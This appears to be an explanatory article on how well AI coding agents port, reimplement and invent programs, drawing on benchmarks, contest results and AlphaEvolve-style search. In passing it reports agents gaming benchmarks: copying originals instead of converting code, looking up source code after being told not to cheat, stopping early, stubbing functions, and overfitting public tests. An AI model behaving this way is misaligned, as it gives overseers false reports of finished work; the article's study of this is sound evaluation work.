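Bun (2026) released the first stable version of the port, Bun 1.4, on 20 August. The release notes list more than 2,900 fixed issues and 1,517 newly passing tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace, but these totals cover everything since version 1.3. Bun reports that the next version fixed another 202 issues. The one after that repaired two regressions, and Bun traces one of them to the previous update rather than to the port. The totals don't separate porting errors from older bugs, so we can't use them to count the mistakes the port introduced beyond the 19 that Sumner lists.

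### How often do agents succeed on their own?

A single success, reported by the person responsible for it, is weak evidence of how often ports work. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on porting 21 open-source programs, ranging from 14 to 211,000 lines. The agents used Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. They received the full source code and had up to four hours per program. Hidden tests operated each program only through its command line or web interface, so the same tests could score a port in any language.

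The agents' ports of larger programs passed far fewer tests. On average, they passed 91.3 percent of the tests for programs under 10,000 lines, 66.9 percent for programs of 10,000 to 50,000 lines, and 15.3 percent for larger ones. The first group contained only three programs, and its average would have been close to 100 percent if one agent had not scored zero on one of them.

The agents usually stopped before their time ran out, after an average of 16 to 39 minutes depending on the agent. With large programs, they often ported the most visible features and ended the session. One wrote 1,059 lines to replace Hugo, a website generator of 122,000 lines. For Taskwarrior, a to-do list manager, agents typically implemented 10 to 12 of more than 52 commands. Nobody sent them back to finish, whereas Sumner kept his agents working until every test passed. The fall in scores is therefore evidence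 of how agents perform when they decide when to stop, and weaker evidence of how large a program they could port under supervision.

A single mistake can also sharply lower a port's test score, which an average doesn't show. Two agents ported the same tool for managing code changes. One port passed 99.5 percent of its tests, while the other passed 0.5 percent because a syntax error prevented the program from loading.

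Some failures again came from false friends. Gitleaks searches code for passwords accidentally left in it, using regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. The usual regular expression libraries in Go and Rust accept slightly different patterns. The GPT-5.2 ports of Gitleaks from Go to Rust passed at most 5.7 percent of the tests. Li and colleagues describe this difference as a genuine barrier between the languages, but both Claude Opus 4.5 ports passed more than 90 percent, so a model could evidently overcome it.

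A later benchmark, *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi et al., August 2026), tested newer models against a much stricter standard. It gave eight models 20 open-source projects to convert, seven of them to another programming language. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the Fable 5 that Sumner used. They worked without human help, with a time limit of 6 to 30 hours depending on the project.

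Each submission went through three stages:

1. A model read the code to check that the agent had really replaced the old technology. A plain copy of the original would pass every test of behaviour, and 30 submissions did pass all the tests without a genuine conversion.
2. The new version had to pass every one of the hidden checks, of which there were more than 6,000 per project on average.
3. Six other agents, with an hour each, searched for a case where the old and new versions behaved differently.

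The models made 520 attempts across various settings, and 28 passed all three stages. Opus 5 did best, with 5 successes in 20 attempts at its best setting. Ports to another language were the hardest category, with 4 successes in 182 attempts. The table lists the ports by size, with 26 attempts at each.

| Project | Port | Lines of code | Genuine ports | Also passed every check | Also survived the six agents |
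|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sqlparse | Python to Go | 4,393 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| JSONata | JavaScript to TypeScript | 9,247 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| acorn | JavaScript to Rust | 9,571 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| go-yaml | Go to Zig | 11,967 | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| cmark | C to Rust | 22,619 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| zlib | C to Java | 22,732 | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| jsonnet | C++ to C# | 39,842 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Program size explains little of the difference in results within this group. No port of the smallest program passed every check, but four ports of zlib did, which is five times as large. How much the two languages differ may matter more. JSONata accounts for three of the four successes, and TypeScript is essentially JavaScript with type declarations added. These results do not contradict the decline that Li and colleagues found, because that decline was steepest above 50,000 lines and none of the seven programs is that large.

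The other 13 projects suggest that the amount of code an agent has to change matters more than the size of the project. Agents successfully replaced the build system of PyCryptodome, which has about 79,000 lines, six times because they could leave most of the code alone. They never managed to move httpbin, a web service of about 2,500 lines, to a different framework.

Across all 20 projects, 58 percent of the genuine conversions passed at least 99 percent of the checks, but only 26 percent passed every check. The third stage then eliminated about two-thirds of the remaining submissions, though how strict it was depended on which agents did the searching. Without the two strongest agents, 46 submissions would have passed instead of 28. Agents therefore rarely produce an exact replacement unaided, as the score of 4 in 182 shows, but a user who can tolerate a few differences would accept many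 more of the ports.

Some of the remaining differences came from behaviour defined outside the program's own code. The original go-yaml, a parser for YAML configuration files, recognizes `2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z` as a date because Go's standard library accepts a comma before fractions of a second. A port to Zig treated the same text as an ordinary string. To avoid this, the agent would have had to know or discover how Go's library handles commas.

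Even an exact port may not be what the requester wants. Five Rust versions of cmark, a program that converts formatted text to web pages, passed all 4,184 checks but failed the first stage because they kept the C version's manual memory management. The judging model's assessment of one was "the original transliterated into unsafe Rust". Sumner had asked for something quite similar as a first step, but Hong and colleagues rejected this kind of port because the reason for moving to Rust was greater memory safety.

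### One C package in seven languages

Unsupervised agents made 52 attempts to port cmark and zlib, which each have about 22,600 lines of C, and none succeeded. *WFDB-x* (Sameni, 2026) reports a much better result with WFDB, a C package for reading and writing medical recordings such as electrocardiograms. Sameni, a biomedical engineer at Emory University, directed Claude Opus 5.5 as it ported about 22,300 lines of the package to Python, C++, Rust, Julia, R, MATLAB/Octave and Kotlin. The initial release took 15 days in October 2026. Claude's work on it would have cost about $1,740 at list prices, but Sameni spent about $160 on AI credits.

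All seven versions pass 1,098 tests that run a command and compare every byte of its output with the expected result. Nearly all the expected results come from running the C programs after Sameni had deliberately changed some of their behavior, such as making them refuse to guess a missing sampling rate. Another 877 tests check a mode that reproduces the unmodified package.

Sameni kept the structure of the original, with one module for each C file in most of the languages. The agents had to finish one language before starting the next. Sameni did not let them change a test or its expected result to make a port pass, and if they suspected an expected result was wrong, they had to report it with evidence. He made the design decisions and reviewed the work at each stage. His instructions came to about 7,300 words over 250 messages, not counting the reviews and program output he pasted in.

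Translating the code was not enough to match the C programs exactly, so every version except the C++ one also includes a layer that imitates C's arithmetic and its handling of text. For example, WFDB stores a checksum, a number computed from a recording that helps detect damaged data. In C, the checksum has only 16 bits, so a sum that grows too large wraps around and may become negative. Python's integers can grow without limit, so the same addition would give a different answer.

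Later, another program generated random recordings and commands, ran the old and new versions, and compared the results. If only some of the ports differed from the C version, those ports were wrong. If all seven gave the same result and it differed from C's, the error was in the C code, which in some cases had read uninitialized memory. A test suite based only on the original's output would have preserved these errors.

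WFDB-x is a single package, so it provides no evidence about the effect of size. The full tests ran on only one kind of Linux system, and the MATLAB version has run only in Octave, a free, largely compatible program. Claude wrote the test cases as well as the code, though the expected answers came from the C version. Nobody has read every line, and WFDB-x did not face the six hostile agents that eliminated most of the otherwise perfect submissions in SWE Refactor Bench.

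### What made the ports work?

Both successful projects had language-independent tests and kept going until every test passed. The first condition was not enough by itself. In both benchmarks the agents had the original program and the tools to build it, so they too could have compared old and new behaviour for as long as their time allowed, but many stopped before they had found all the differences. Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, rejects the argument that Bun's port was easy because the agents had an oracle. He stresses that somebody also had to build the verification system and direct the agents properly.

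Keeping the existing architecture also helped. Sumner and Sameni both had their agents translate file by file, which reduced the number of new decisions and made mistakes easier to trace. Sumner did change the architecture by splitting Bun into crates, but his preparations were insufficient, and he had to add two rounds of work to decide where code should go and then move it. Some of the design was also not explicit in the source code, such as the lifetimes in Bun and the arithmetic rules in WFDB. Sumner and Sameni each wrote this information down once, in a table or a shared layer, so that their agents did not have to guess.

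The third common factor was an expert who corrected the process. When agents fill in empty functions to satisfy a compiler, or stop after porting a fifth of a program's commands, somebody has to notice and change their instructions. Sumner and Sameni also knew their programs well enough to recognize when a plausible result was wrong.

How much each condition contributed is uncertain, because the expert-led ports and the benchmarks differed in other ways. Sameni used a newer model than Hong and colleagues did, gave it days instead of hours, and let it see the tests. At list prices, the model's work on WFDB-x cost about $250 per language, while the best setting of Opus 5 cost about $75 per project. People who lead a failed port are also less likely to write about it. A fairer comparison would have the same model port the same program with and without an expert, using the same tests and budget.

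## Can models design a program when only its behaviour is given?

In a reimplementation, the agent can run the old program but cannot read its source code, so it has to choose the parts, data structures and algorithms itself. With the mailing list program, for example, it could enter "Ann@shop.org" followed by "ann@shop.org" and get only the first one back, which would show that the program keeps the first spelling, a detail the written specification left open. Entering the same address with a space in front would show that the program treats it as a different address. But the output is the same whether the program looks addresses up in a set or compares every pair, so the agent has to choose between those methods itself.

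### How MirrorCode works

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is a benchmark that sets agents this kind of task with 25 existing programs. Epoch AI, a research institute, developed it with METR, which evaluates AI systems. The programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for compression, cryptography and bioinformatics, and users operate all of them by typing commands. Epoch AI describes the procedure in detail:

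1. The agent receives the original program in a form it can run but not read, together with documentation and a sample of the tests. It may run the program on any input. It has no internet access, so it cannot look up the source code.
2. The agent writes its own version in an assigned language. The benchmark covers six languages, including Go and the much rarer Ada.
3. While it works, the agent can score its code against the sample tests and then carry on. If the session grows too long for the model to take in at once, the agent software condenses it.
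4. After the agent submits its code, the scoring software copies it to a separate environment that does not contain the original program and runs the tests, including the hidden ones. On average, 34 percent of the tests are hidden.

To pass a test, the new program must print exactly the same text as the original, including any error messages. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and an attempt counts as a solution only if it passes every one.

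Without hidden tests, an agent could pass by writing a table that pairs each test input with its expected output. Removing the original program before scoring prevents an agent from passing with a few lines of code that run it. Epoch AI also instructed some agents to cheat, and none succeeded with the current set-up.

### What the agents could rebuild

Epoch AI published the full results in June 2026. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports solve rates of 56 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, 44 percent for GPT-5.5 and 32 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the tested models reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none solved any of the large ones. Even the failed attempts typically passed at least 90 percent of the tests.

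The best-known case is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which makes the agent roughly 6 to 49 times faster, assuming 40-hour weeks. The new version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an edge case in a rarely used command for changing date annotations. Gotree therefore still counts as unsolved under the benchmark's rule, though Epoch AI reasonably calls the result near-perfect.

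Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes more results from the MirrorCode paper. Seventeen of the 25 programs had at least one perfect attempt, and four more had an attempt that passed over 99 percent of the tests. Agents had the most trouble with ruff, which checks and reformats Python code, and also struggled with a mathematics package and an email authentication library. According to the paper, Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language. This seems to conflict with the failure of every model on the large programs. Both can be true if pkl was a near miss like gotree, or if the size categories do not follow line counts. Line counts can mislead here, since qsv_select, which only selects and reorders the columns of a table, is listed at 87,000 lines.

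The models were improving quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30 percent, all of them simpler programs such as a calendar utility.

### A bleaker result from ProgramBench

Seven weeks before the full MirrorCode results, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) reported that no model could fully rebuild any of its 200 open-source programs. These range from 212 lines to 2.7 million and include the SQLite database, the PHP interpreter and the video tool FFmpeg. The agent gets the executable program and its documentation, and chooses which language to write in. It has up to 1,000 steps and six hours, and never sees the tests.

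Agents also wrote the tests. For each program, an agent with access to the source code ran the original on many inputs and recorded what it printed and which files it changed. The agent then checked which lines of source code the tests had not reached and wrote more tests for those. The researchers discarded any test that the original did not pass every time, and any that a dummy program could pass. The median program ended up with 770 tests. In a sample of 100 programs, the tests ran about 80 percent of the source code on average, compared with 57 percent for the project developers' own tests.

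Yang and colleagues tested nine models in May 2026. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95 percent of the tests on six of the 200 programs (3 percent). Opus 4.6 reached that level on 2.5 percent of the programs and Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6 percent. The other six models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not reach it on any program. The models came closest on small utilities such as fzf, a search tool, and were far from reproducing FFmpeg or PHP.

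These scores describe the models available in the spring of 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. Later scores need checking because Snorkel AI (2026) mentions a report by the ProgramBench team that agents had gamed the benchmark even with the internet blocked.

### Why did the two benchmarks disagree?

Opus 4.7 was the best model on both benchmarks, so the choice of models cannot explain the difference. The table compares the rest of the set-up.

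| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Number of programs | 25 | 200 |
| Size of the originals | About 16,000 lines for gotree, 61,000 for pkl | Median of 8,635 lines, maximum of 2.7 million |
| Tests the agent can see | About two-thirds | None |
| Programming language | Assigned | The agent's choice |
| Limits per attempt | One billion tokens for small and medium programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps and six hours |
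| Agent software | Command line, text editor and a scoring tool | Deliberately minimal, without a scoring tool |
| Condition for solving a program | Every test passes | Every test passes |
| Programs Opus 4.7 solved | 56 percent | None |

Program size does not seem to be the main obstacle. Half of the ProgramBench programs, about a hundred, have fewer than 8,635 lines, little more than half the size of gotree. If size were the main obstacle, Opus 4.7 should have solved many of them.

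Both benchmarks use the same strict rule, so the rule cannot explain the gap either, but it does make a score of zero look worse than it is. If a rebuilt program had a 99 percent chance of passing each of 770 independent tests, it would have about a 1 in 2,300 chance of passing them all. At 99.9 percent per test, the chance would be 46 percent. Real tests are not independent, because one mistake often breaks several, but small improvements in reliability can still produce sudden jumps in the solve rate.

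Something similar happened on *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), a benchmark from Replit, a company whose agent builds software for people who don't write code. Agents built 17 web products through a series of 241 feature requests. The three strongest models passed up to 98 percent of the test plans, but at most 65 percent of their builds worked completely. Within one family of models, the share of fully working builds rose from 3 to 53 percent over three releases. Unlike in reimplementation, the agents worked from written requests.

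The agents did very different amounts of work. Running Opus 4.7 cost $3.81 on the average ProgramBench program and 66 times as much on gotree. The six-hour limit was rarely the reason, because the agent submitted its program voluntarily in 98.1 percent of the ProgramBench attempts. Yang and colleagues infer that the limits did not hold the models back. That is probably right, but the agents might have continued for much longer if they had received feedback on what was still wrong.

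Visible tests provide that information. When a MirrorCode agent runs the scoring tool and 40 tests fail, the results show that the program is unfinished and where to look. A ProgramBench agent can compare its program with the original any number of times, but it has to come up with the comparisons itself. GPT 5.4 made few of them. It averaged 16 model calls per program, wrote nearly all of its code in one step, and in 39.5 percent of attempts never changed a file after creating it. Agents that ported large programs without supervision also stopped early.

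Persistence alone is not enough, though. Sonnet 4.6 cost $27.09 per program, seven times as much as Opus 4.7, but reached the 95 percent level on fewer programs. The visible tests were probably the most important difference between the two benchmarks, but nobody has tested this by adding them to ProgramBench and changing nothing else.

Some of the ProgramBench tests may also have been at fault. Vetto found problems in the original benchmark, including duplicate tests, flawed environments and unfair requirements, and responded with *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 new tasks of the same kind. Vetto is promoting its own replacement, and Yang and colleagues' audit of all 200 programs found no test that used an undocumented option. But because every test must pass, a single unfair test makes a program impossible to solve.

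### Long functions in a few files

In ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues also compared the agents' designs with the human ones. They included only attempts that passed at least 75 percent of the tests, which left 207 attempts at 88 programs.

The rebuilt programs were much shorter than the originals, with a median of 1,173 lines compared with 3,068. They also had fewer files, with a median of 3 compared with 15. The agent used fewer levels of folders than the human developers in 67 percent of cases and more in only 2 percent. The agents also wrote fewer and longer functions, as the next table shows. The figures for the originals vary because each model reached the 75 percent threshold on different programs.

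| Model | Functions in the original (median) | Functions in the rebuilt program (median) | Lines per function in the original (average) | Lines per function in the rebuilt program (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 | 25 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 | 24 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 26 | 42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 88 | 9 | 24 | 26 |

Yang and colleagues summarize this as a preference for "monolithic, single-file implementations". "Single-file" is a slight exaggeration, since the median is three files, but the agents' programs are clearly structured differently from the human ones.

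It is harder to say whether that structure is worse. Some of the code is missing because the programs are incomplete, since an attempt could fail a quarter of the tests and still be included. The choice of language also matters, because agents used Python in 36 percent of all attempts, more than any other language, and Python usually needs fewer lines than the C, Go and Rust of the originals.

The human developers also had reasons to divide their code that the agents lacked. The median original program had 22 contributors and was almost eight years old. Separate files let several people work at once and help a newcomer find the right place to make a change. An agent gains little from this when it works alone for a few hours on a program that only a test suite will use. Dividing the code less may suit the benchmark but be a poor choice for a product that a company has to maintain.

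### Does matching behaviour show good design?

If an agent's program reproduces gotree's behaviour across 2,000 tests, that is evidence that the agent can produce an adequate design. The program's 40 commands have to read the same file formats and apply the same rules, and a badly confused structure would make it very hard to get that many tests right.

But the tests cannot distinguish an adequate design from a good one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests ignore speed and memory use, and that a rebuilt program could be orders of magnitude slower than the original. The tests also do not measure how easily someone could extend the program.

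A different objection, from a reader's comment below Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), is that most of the MirrorCode programs are collections of standard functions with little architecture, so an agent can rebuild them one small piece at a time. This seems fair for a toolkit of separate commands, because the documentation lists the commands, which suggests how to divide up the program. The user interface, which is part of the design, is also fixed, so a reimplementation leaves the agent less to design than it first appears.

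The objection is weaker for a configuration language such as pkl. The implementation has to parse and evaluate code in which any feature of the language can appear in combination with the others, so an agent cannot treat the features as separate small tasks. The near-complete failure on the largest programs fits the objection, but it fits other explanations equally well, such as the greater number of details an agent has to get right.

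### Could the models have remembered the originals?

All the original programs are open source, so their code was probably in the models' training data. An agent that seems to invent a design might be reproducing the original program's design.

Epoch AI screened its programs for signs of memorization. Agents rebuilt several programs for which the screen found no signs and failed to rebuild others for which it found some. Epoch AI concludes that memorization did not dominate the results, but cannot rule out that it contributed. For example, a model could have learned roughly how a program's original code was organized without being able to reproduce any of the files.

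In another test, Yang and colleagues forbade agents from using the original program's language, which should lower their scores if they were reciting code. Scores fell noticeably for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2 percent and the others hardly changed. The improvement may have occurred because the rule pushed many agents toward Python, which they may handle better.

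Neither outcome is much evidence about whether a model relied on memory. A model that remembers a program in Go can translate it into Python as it writes, and models port code fairly well, so the rule detects only word-for-word copying. The same applies to MirrorCode, where Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several languages.

Vetto argues that a model cannot necessarily retrieve a program it has seen. It draws an analogy with the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot answer questions that start from B. Similarly, a model that has read a program's code may not be able to recover the code from the program's behaviour. The analogy is only partly convincing, because developers usually keep documentation and code in the same repository. A model trained on whole repositories, like Qwen3-Coder-Next, will often have seen the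 two together, and both benchmarks give the agent the documentation.

The failures are better evidence against simple recall. SQLite, PHP and FFmpeg are among the most famous open-source programs, so the agents should have done better on them if success came mainly from recall. Instead, they did best on simple utilities. Complexity seems to have mattered more than exposure, although short programs may also be easier for a model to recall than long ones.

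Many agents looked up the source code when they could. Yang and colleagues ran a version of ProgramBench with internet access and told the agents not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged 36 percent of Sonnet 4.6's attempts, 21 percent of Opus 4.6's and 20 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's, mostly for finding the original code online, which turns the task from reimplementation into porting. The judges disagreed on 40 to 57 percent of these models' attempts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

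The question of memory would be much easier to settle with programs that nobody had published before the models' training ended. Epoch AI predicts that the abilities it measured will carry over to such programs.

### How much of this is translation?

The published results do not support the supplied-design claim's prediction that models port programs more reliably than they reimplement them from behaviour alone. In SWE Refactor Bench, where agents had the source code, 12 of 182 attempts to port a program to another language were genuine ports that passed every check. On MirrorCode, an older model without the source code solved 56 percent of the tasks.

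These figures are not a fair comparison, because MirrorCode includes some very small programs and SWE Refactor Bench runs thousands of checks per project. Source code surely helps an agent that uses it well. But the contrast suggests that having tests to work against matters at least as much as having the design, and the agents that ported Bun had both.

The gotree result is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the translation view, in which models cannot work out how to build anything substantial. Defending that version requires claiming that Opus 4.7 remembered the structure of a 16,000-line program well enough to rebuild it, which is possible but has little direct evidence. The recall claim has also become less plausible, but results on programs that were public all along cannot refute it.

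Neither benchmark tests whether a model can decide *what* to build. In ProgramBench, the four models that Yang and colleagues examined most closely used 23 to 34 percent of their actions to run or inspect the original program. Yang and colleagues compare this to a developer asking a product manager what a certain option should output. But running the original program always shows the output immediately, whereas a product manager may not have thought about what it should be.

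## Can models find a solution method that nobody has given them?

An agent that rebuilds a program can run the original whenever it needs to know what the program should do. Other tasks come with no original program or method, only a way to check the answer. Programming contests include many such tasks, and organizers of the major contests write new problems every time, so entrants cannot look up the solutions.

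### Contests with right and wrong answers

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams of three. At the 2025 World Finals, 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. Only perfect solutions earned points, and faster teams ranked higher (Lin and Cheng, 2025, *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*).

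OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems. According to two OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison, GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. Eleven solutions were correct on the first submission, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. They also said that the models could run their code but had no internet access, and that OpenAI had not trained them specifically for the contest. The winning human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 problems, according to the standings on CPHOF, an archive of contest results. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, fast enough that it would have placed second among the university teams. The organizers confirmed that Gemini's solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them.

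Gemini solved Problem C, which none of the university teams solved. A network of ducts carries liquid to several reservoirs, and the task is to fill them all as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many configurations.

Lin and Cheng explain that Gemini began by giving each reservoir a priority. For any fixed set of priorities, it could find the best configuration by dynamic programming, a standard technique that solves a problem by first solving smaller parts of it. Gemini then used the minimax theorem, a result from game theory, to find the right priorities. Let fᵢ(x) be the rate at which reservoir i fills under configuration x, as a share of its capacity, and let the priorities wᵢ be non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The theorem then gives

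max over x of (the smallest fᵢ(x)) = min over w of (max over x of Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x))

The left side is the original problem, because the slowest reservoir determines when all of them are full. The right side requires finding the priorities that make the best weighted flow as small as possible. The graph of that flow against the priorities is shaped like a bowl. A program can find the bottom by comparing the height at two points, discarding the part that cannot contain the lowest point, and repeating. All these techniques are in textbooks, but nobody had told Gemini to combine them.

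There is no AI result from the 2026 ICPC World Finals yet. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates as 15 to 20 November 2026, but ICPC now lists the event for April 2027.

The best evidence from 2026 comes from the algorithm final of the World Tour Finals run by AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. This final is a good test of whether a model can find a method because its problems require a lot of thought but are relatively easy to implement, according to Przemysław Dębiak, a leading competitor known as Psyho. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300. No human solved problem C or E. The system had no internet access and consisted of a model comparable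 to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computing power during the contest.

After two hours, the system had tried problems D and E several times without success, and it took about three hours to solve D. OpenAI's Borys Minaiev said the two problems were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen, and that six months earlier the system could not have solved most of the five. OpenAI sponsored the event, but the human finalists faced the same problems.

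A system from Nvidia achieved a similar result at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that the system scored 535.4 out of 600 points under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The best student scored 498.27.

In Ginsburg's results on the previous year's problems, search improved the score slightly more than training did. A small model scored 130 points before training on contest problems and 291 after it. When the trained model could also search by generating, evaluating and refining many different solutions, it scored 468, above the gold medal threshold of 438.3.

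In the earlier experiment by Hadhoud and colleagues, GPT-5 solved more contest problems when it had an expert's explanation. The winning systems of 2026 had no such explanations. Their success does not refute the claim that a supplied design makes success more likely, because nobody ran the same systems with the method supplied. An explanation of problem D would presumably have saved OpenAI's system most of those three hours.

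### Contests with no perfect answer

In AtCoder's heuristic contests, entrants try to get the highest score on a problem for which nobody expects a perfect answer, such as planning production in a factory. They can keep improving their programs until the contest ends.

In 2025, an OpenAI model worked on the heuristic final for ten hours without human help and came second. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* reports that the winner, Dębiak, won by about 9.5 percent.

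The 2026 final lasted two days. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, entrants had to wait at least five minutes between submissions, and the final ranking used inputs not used in the provisional one. A program tuned too closely to the provisional inputs would therefore have done worse in the final ranking. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the organizers chose a problem they hoped would favour humans, but OpenAI's system won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

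Much more is known about how an agent found its method in a smaller contest in December 2025. The Tokyo company Sakana AI entered its ALE-Agent in a four-hour AtCoder contest, and the agent finished first, ahead of 804 human participants. The problem involved machines that produce apples, machines that build those machines, and so on. Entrants had to write a program that decides which machines to upgrade, and in what order, over 500 steps.

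The problem setters expected a two-stage solution. First, a quick method would compare many overall plans, such as a greedy method, which chooses whatever looks best at each step. Simulated annealing would then improve the promising plans by making small random changes. It keeps the changes that help and sometimes accepts one that hurts to avoid getting stuck, though less often over time.

ALE-Agent also built a plan greedily and refined it by simulated annealing, with two additions. When building the plan, it gave machines that were not yet running a "virtual power", so that an investment could count before it brought any return. When refining the plan, it sometimes discarded a large part and rebuilt it greedily. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests at AtCoder, explained that small changes rarely change the overall strategy, and that the large rebuilds probably gave the agent its advantage.

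Sakana AI's description of this as "original scientific discovery" is too generous, because changing large parts of a solution at once is an established technique in optimization, and Iwata noted that the human runner-up, yosupo, had also used large rearrangements. But Iwata also wrote that the agent's solution exceeded the authors' expectations, while its earlier ones had usually stayed within them.

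Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to struggle because he thought a good greedy method required insights from experiments. He found no such insights in the agent's logs and judged that humans were still better at getting them. The agent made up for this with a huge number of trials. It called GPT-5.2 2,654 times and Gemini 3 Pro 2,119 times, and the whole attempt cost about $1,300. This was ALE-Agent's first win, and the agent's overall rating at the time would have placed it only 66th among active users.

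### Search guided by a scoring program

Contest systems have hours to find a method, but the same approach can run for much longer on a problem that nobody has solved. The best-known system for this is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians using the system, explains that a user describes the problem in ordinary language and provides a first program, typically a naive one. The user also needs an evaluator, a program that runs each candidate and gives it a score. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

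1. It selects programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed programs and scores them.
4. The best correct programs go into the database, where they can become the starting point for later changes.

A search that always continued from the highest-scoring program could easily get stuck, because a better approach may score worse at first. AlphaEvolve therefore also tries to keep its programs diverse, for instance by dividing them into "islands" that develop separately. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that such systems typically repeat the cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

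AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly in graphics, scientific simulations and language models. The usual method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries in the result. For example, if the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d) and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), the top right entry of the result is af + bh.

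In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes only seven. He computed the top right entry as

af + bh = a(f − h) + (a + b)h

This still takes two multiplications and adds some extra work, but each of the two products on the right also helps to compute another entry. By sharing products this way, Strassen saved one multiplication overall.

Multiplying two four-by-four matrices the usual way takes 64 multiplications of numbers. Strassen's method takes 49, because it splits each matrix into four two-by-two blocks and multiplies blocks seven times, using seven multiplications of numbers each time. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. A method from 1970 needs only 46, but it can't be applied to blocks because it relies on a × b being equal to b × a, which is not generally true of matrices.

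The new method can be applied repeatedly, so the saving grows with the size of the table. For tables with 1,024 rows and columns, five rounds of the new method take 48⁵, or about 255 million, multiplications. Five rounds of Strassen's method take 49⁵, or about 282 million, which is nearly 11 percent more. The practical benefit is smaller, because additions and memory access also take time, and most applications use real numbers rather than complex ones.

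AlphaEvolve started with a program that searches for multiplication methods by numerical optimization, and improved that program until it found the method with 48 products. The language models helped search for a better program, but they did not write down the 48 products directly.

A successor from 2026 works on a problem that is easier to picture. In a table of zeros and ones, how many ones can there be if no two rows both have ones in the same two columns? With three rows and three columns, the answer is six:

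```text
0 1 1
1 0 1
1 1 0
```

Every row with two ones uses a pair of columns that no other row may use. Three columns form only three pairs, and the table above uses all of them. Seven ones would need at least five pairs, so six is the maximum.

This is the simplest case of the Zarankiewicz problem. For larger tables and larger forbidden patterns, the maximum number of ones is often unknown. Finding a table that avoids the pattern and has more ones than any previous table proves that the maximum is at least that high. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports new bounds from a search based on OpenEvolve, an open-source program inspired by AlphaEvolve. A reader can verify such a table without trusting the model by checking it for the forbidden pattern.

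### What changes during the search?

A high final score does not show how a system reached it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four open-source systems on 16 tasks in mathematics and programming. The models used included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which have since been overtaken by newer ones. Another model assigned each program change to one or more of nine categories, and its labels exactly matched a human's for 74.5 percent of the changes in a sample.

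The models most often adjusted numbers already in the program. Changes to a program's structure were less common but more likely to raise the score. In one such change, a model replaced a 14-sided arrangement of points with two nested seven-sided ones.

Much of the search was wasted. About 30 percent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. After the 100 rounds of a run on a mathematical task, the best program was typically only six changes away from the first one. Pelleriti and colleagues call the usual pattern "jackpot-then-flat", meaning a large gain followed by little improvement.

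Some of the gains were also illusory. On the programming tasks, which came from AtCoder's heuristic contests, the researchers rescored the programs with private tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of their problems, meaning their programs had improved on the public tests but not in general. On one problem, one system's rating on the private tests rose by 1,606 points, while another's fell by 1,610 even though its public score had improved.

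These findings make the process look much less like human insight, but its successes are still real, just as a person who finds a proof after many failed attempts has still found it.

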